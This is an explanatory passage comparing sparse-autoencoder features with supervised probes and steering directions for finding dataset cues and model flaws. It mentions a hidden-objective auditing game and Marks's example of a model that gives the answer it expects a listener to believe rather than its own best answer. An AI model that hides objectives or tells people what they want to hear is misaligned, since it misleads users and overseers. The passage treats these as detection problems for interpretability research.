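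In the cases that have been checked, simpler methods would often have found the same cues as sparse-autoencoder features. Kantamneni and colleagues found a punctuation feature that separated human from machine-written text with an AUC of 0.82, because the machine's texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Counting the last characters would have revealed this difference. An ordinary probe also revealed the punctuation cue, because it responded most to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of general text.

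Another feature led the researchers to suspect errors in CoLA, a standard test of grammar. A vote by three language models on 1,000 of its sentences disagreed with 25% of the labels. Logistic regression had also picked out sentences with wrong labels, although the feature was more accurate on the mislabelled examples. Marks reports that searching the training data by meaning was a good baseline in the hidden-objective auditing game.

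A probe gives one direction that mixes everything useful for the prediction, so a strong signal for violence might hide a weaker one for question marks. Features have the advantage of showing these signals separately. Inspecting features from a published dictionary takes little work, and Smith and colleagues note that the dictionary can come from a different model if the problem is in the data.

That convenience also limits the evidence, because finding a fault in the data, such as a question mark that appears in only one half of a dataset, doesn't show where a flaw is located in a trained model. Most of these searches also ranked features against labels the team already had, for clicks or harmful intent, so they could find only flaws that affected what those labels measured.

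### A known cue without labels

Marks thinks discovery accounts for the smaller part of interpretability's expected value, perhaps 35%. He puts more weight on SHIFT's setting, where the cue is known but no data separates it from the task. The difference of means fails in that setting, as the calculation with $(1,1)$ showed. Features can work because the dictionary was trained on other text, in which gender and profession vary separately.

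One reply to Marks is that this may not happen often in practice if researchers put enough effort into creating the missing data. AxBench supports this reply, since GPT-4o-mini wrote its examples for less than $0.00006 each, which puts 144 of them at under a cent. A researcher worried about gender could ask a model for biographies of male nurses and fit a probe to those. The examples might contain artefacts, such as a full stop at the end of every text, but a careful researcher can check for these.

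Marks's harder example is a model that might be giving either its own best answer or the answer it expects a person to believe. People can easily write questions on which the two differ if they can check the facts, but otherwise nobody knows how to label the answer. A dictionary might contain a separate feature for what the listener believes, but the biographies experiment was too easy to show that this would work.

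### Using both

When someone can name a concept and give examples of it, the results favour supervised directions over features. They favour a linear probe for detection and the difference of means, rather than the probe, for steering. LEACE is the natural choice for removal, although none of these comparisons tested it against ablating features. Features are more useful earlier, when nobody knows what to label. If no one can write the labels, features may be the only option apart from a concept bottleneck.

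Wu and colleagues note that sparse-autoencoder features and supervised directions can complement each other. An investigator could read the features that best predict a model's bad answers and choose one, such as "question marks" or "flattery", as a hypothesis. The investigator could then have a language model write examples with and without it, and fit a direction to those examples. The repair would depend on examples that anyone can read, and a second investigator could repeat it without the sparse autoencoder.
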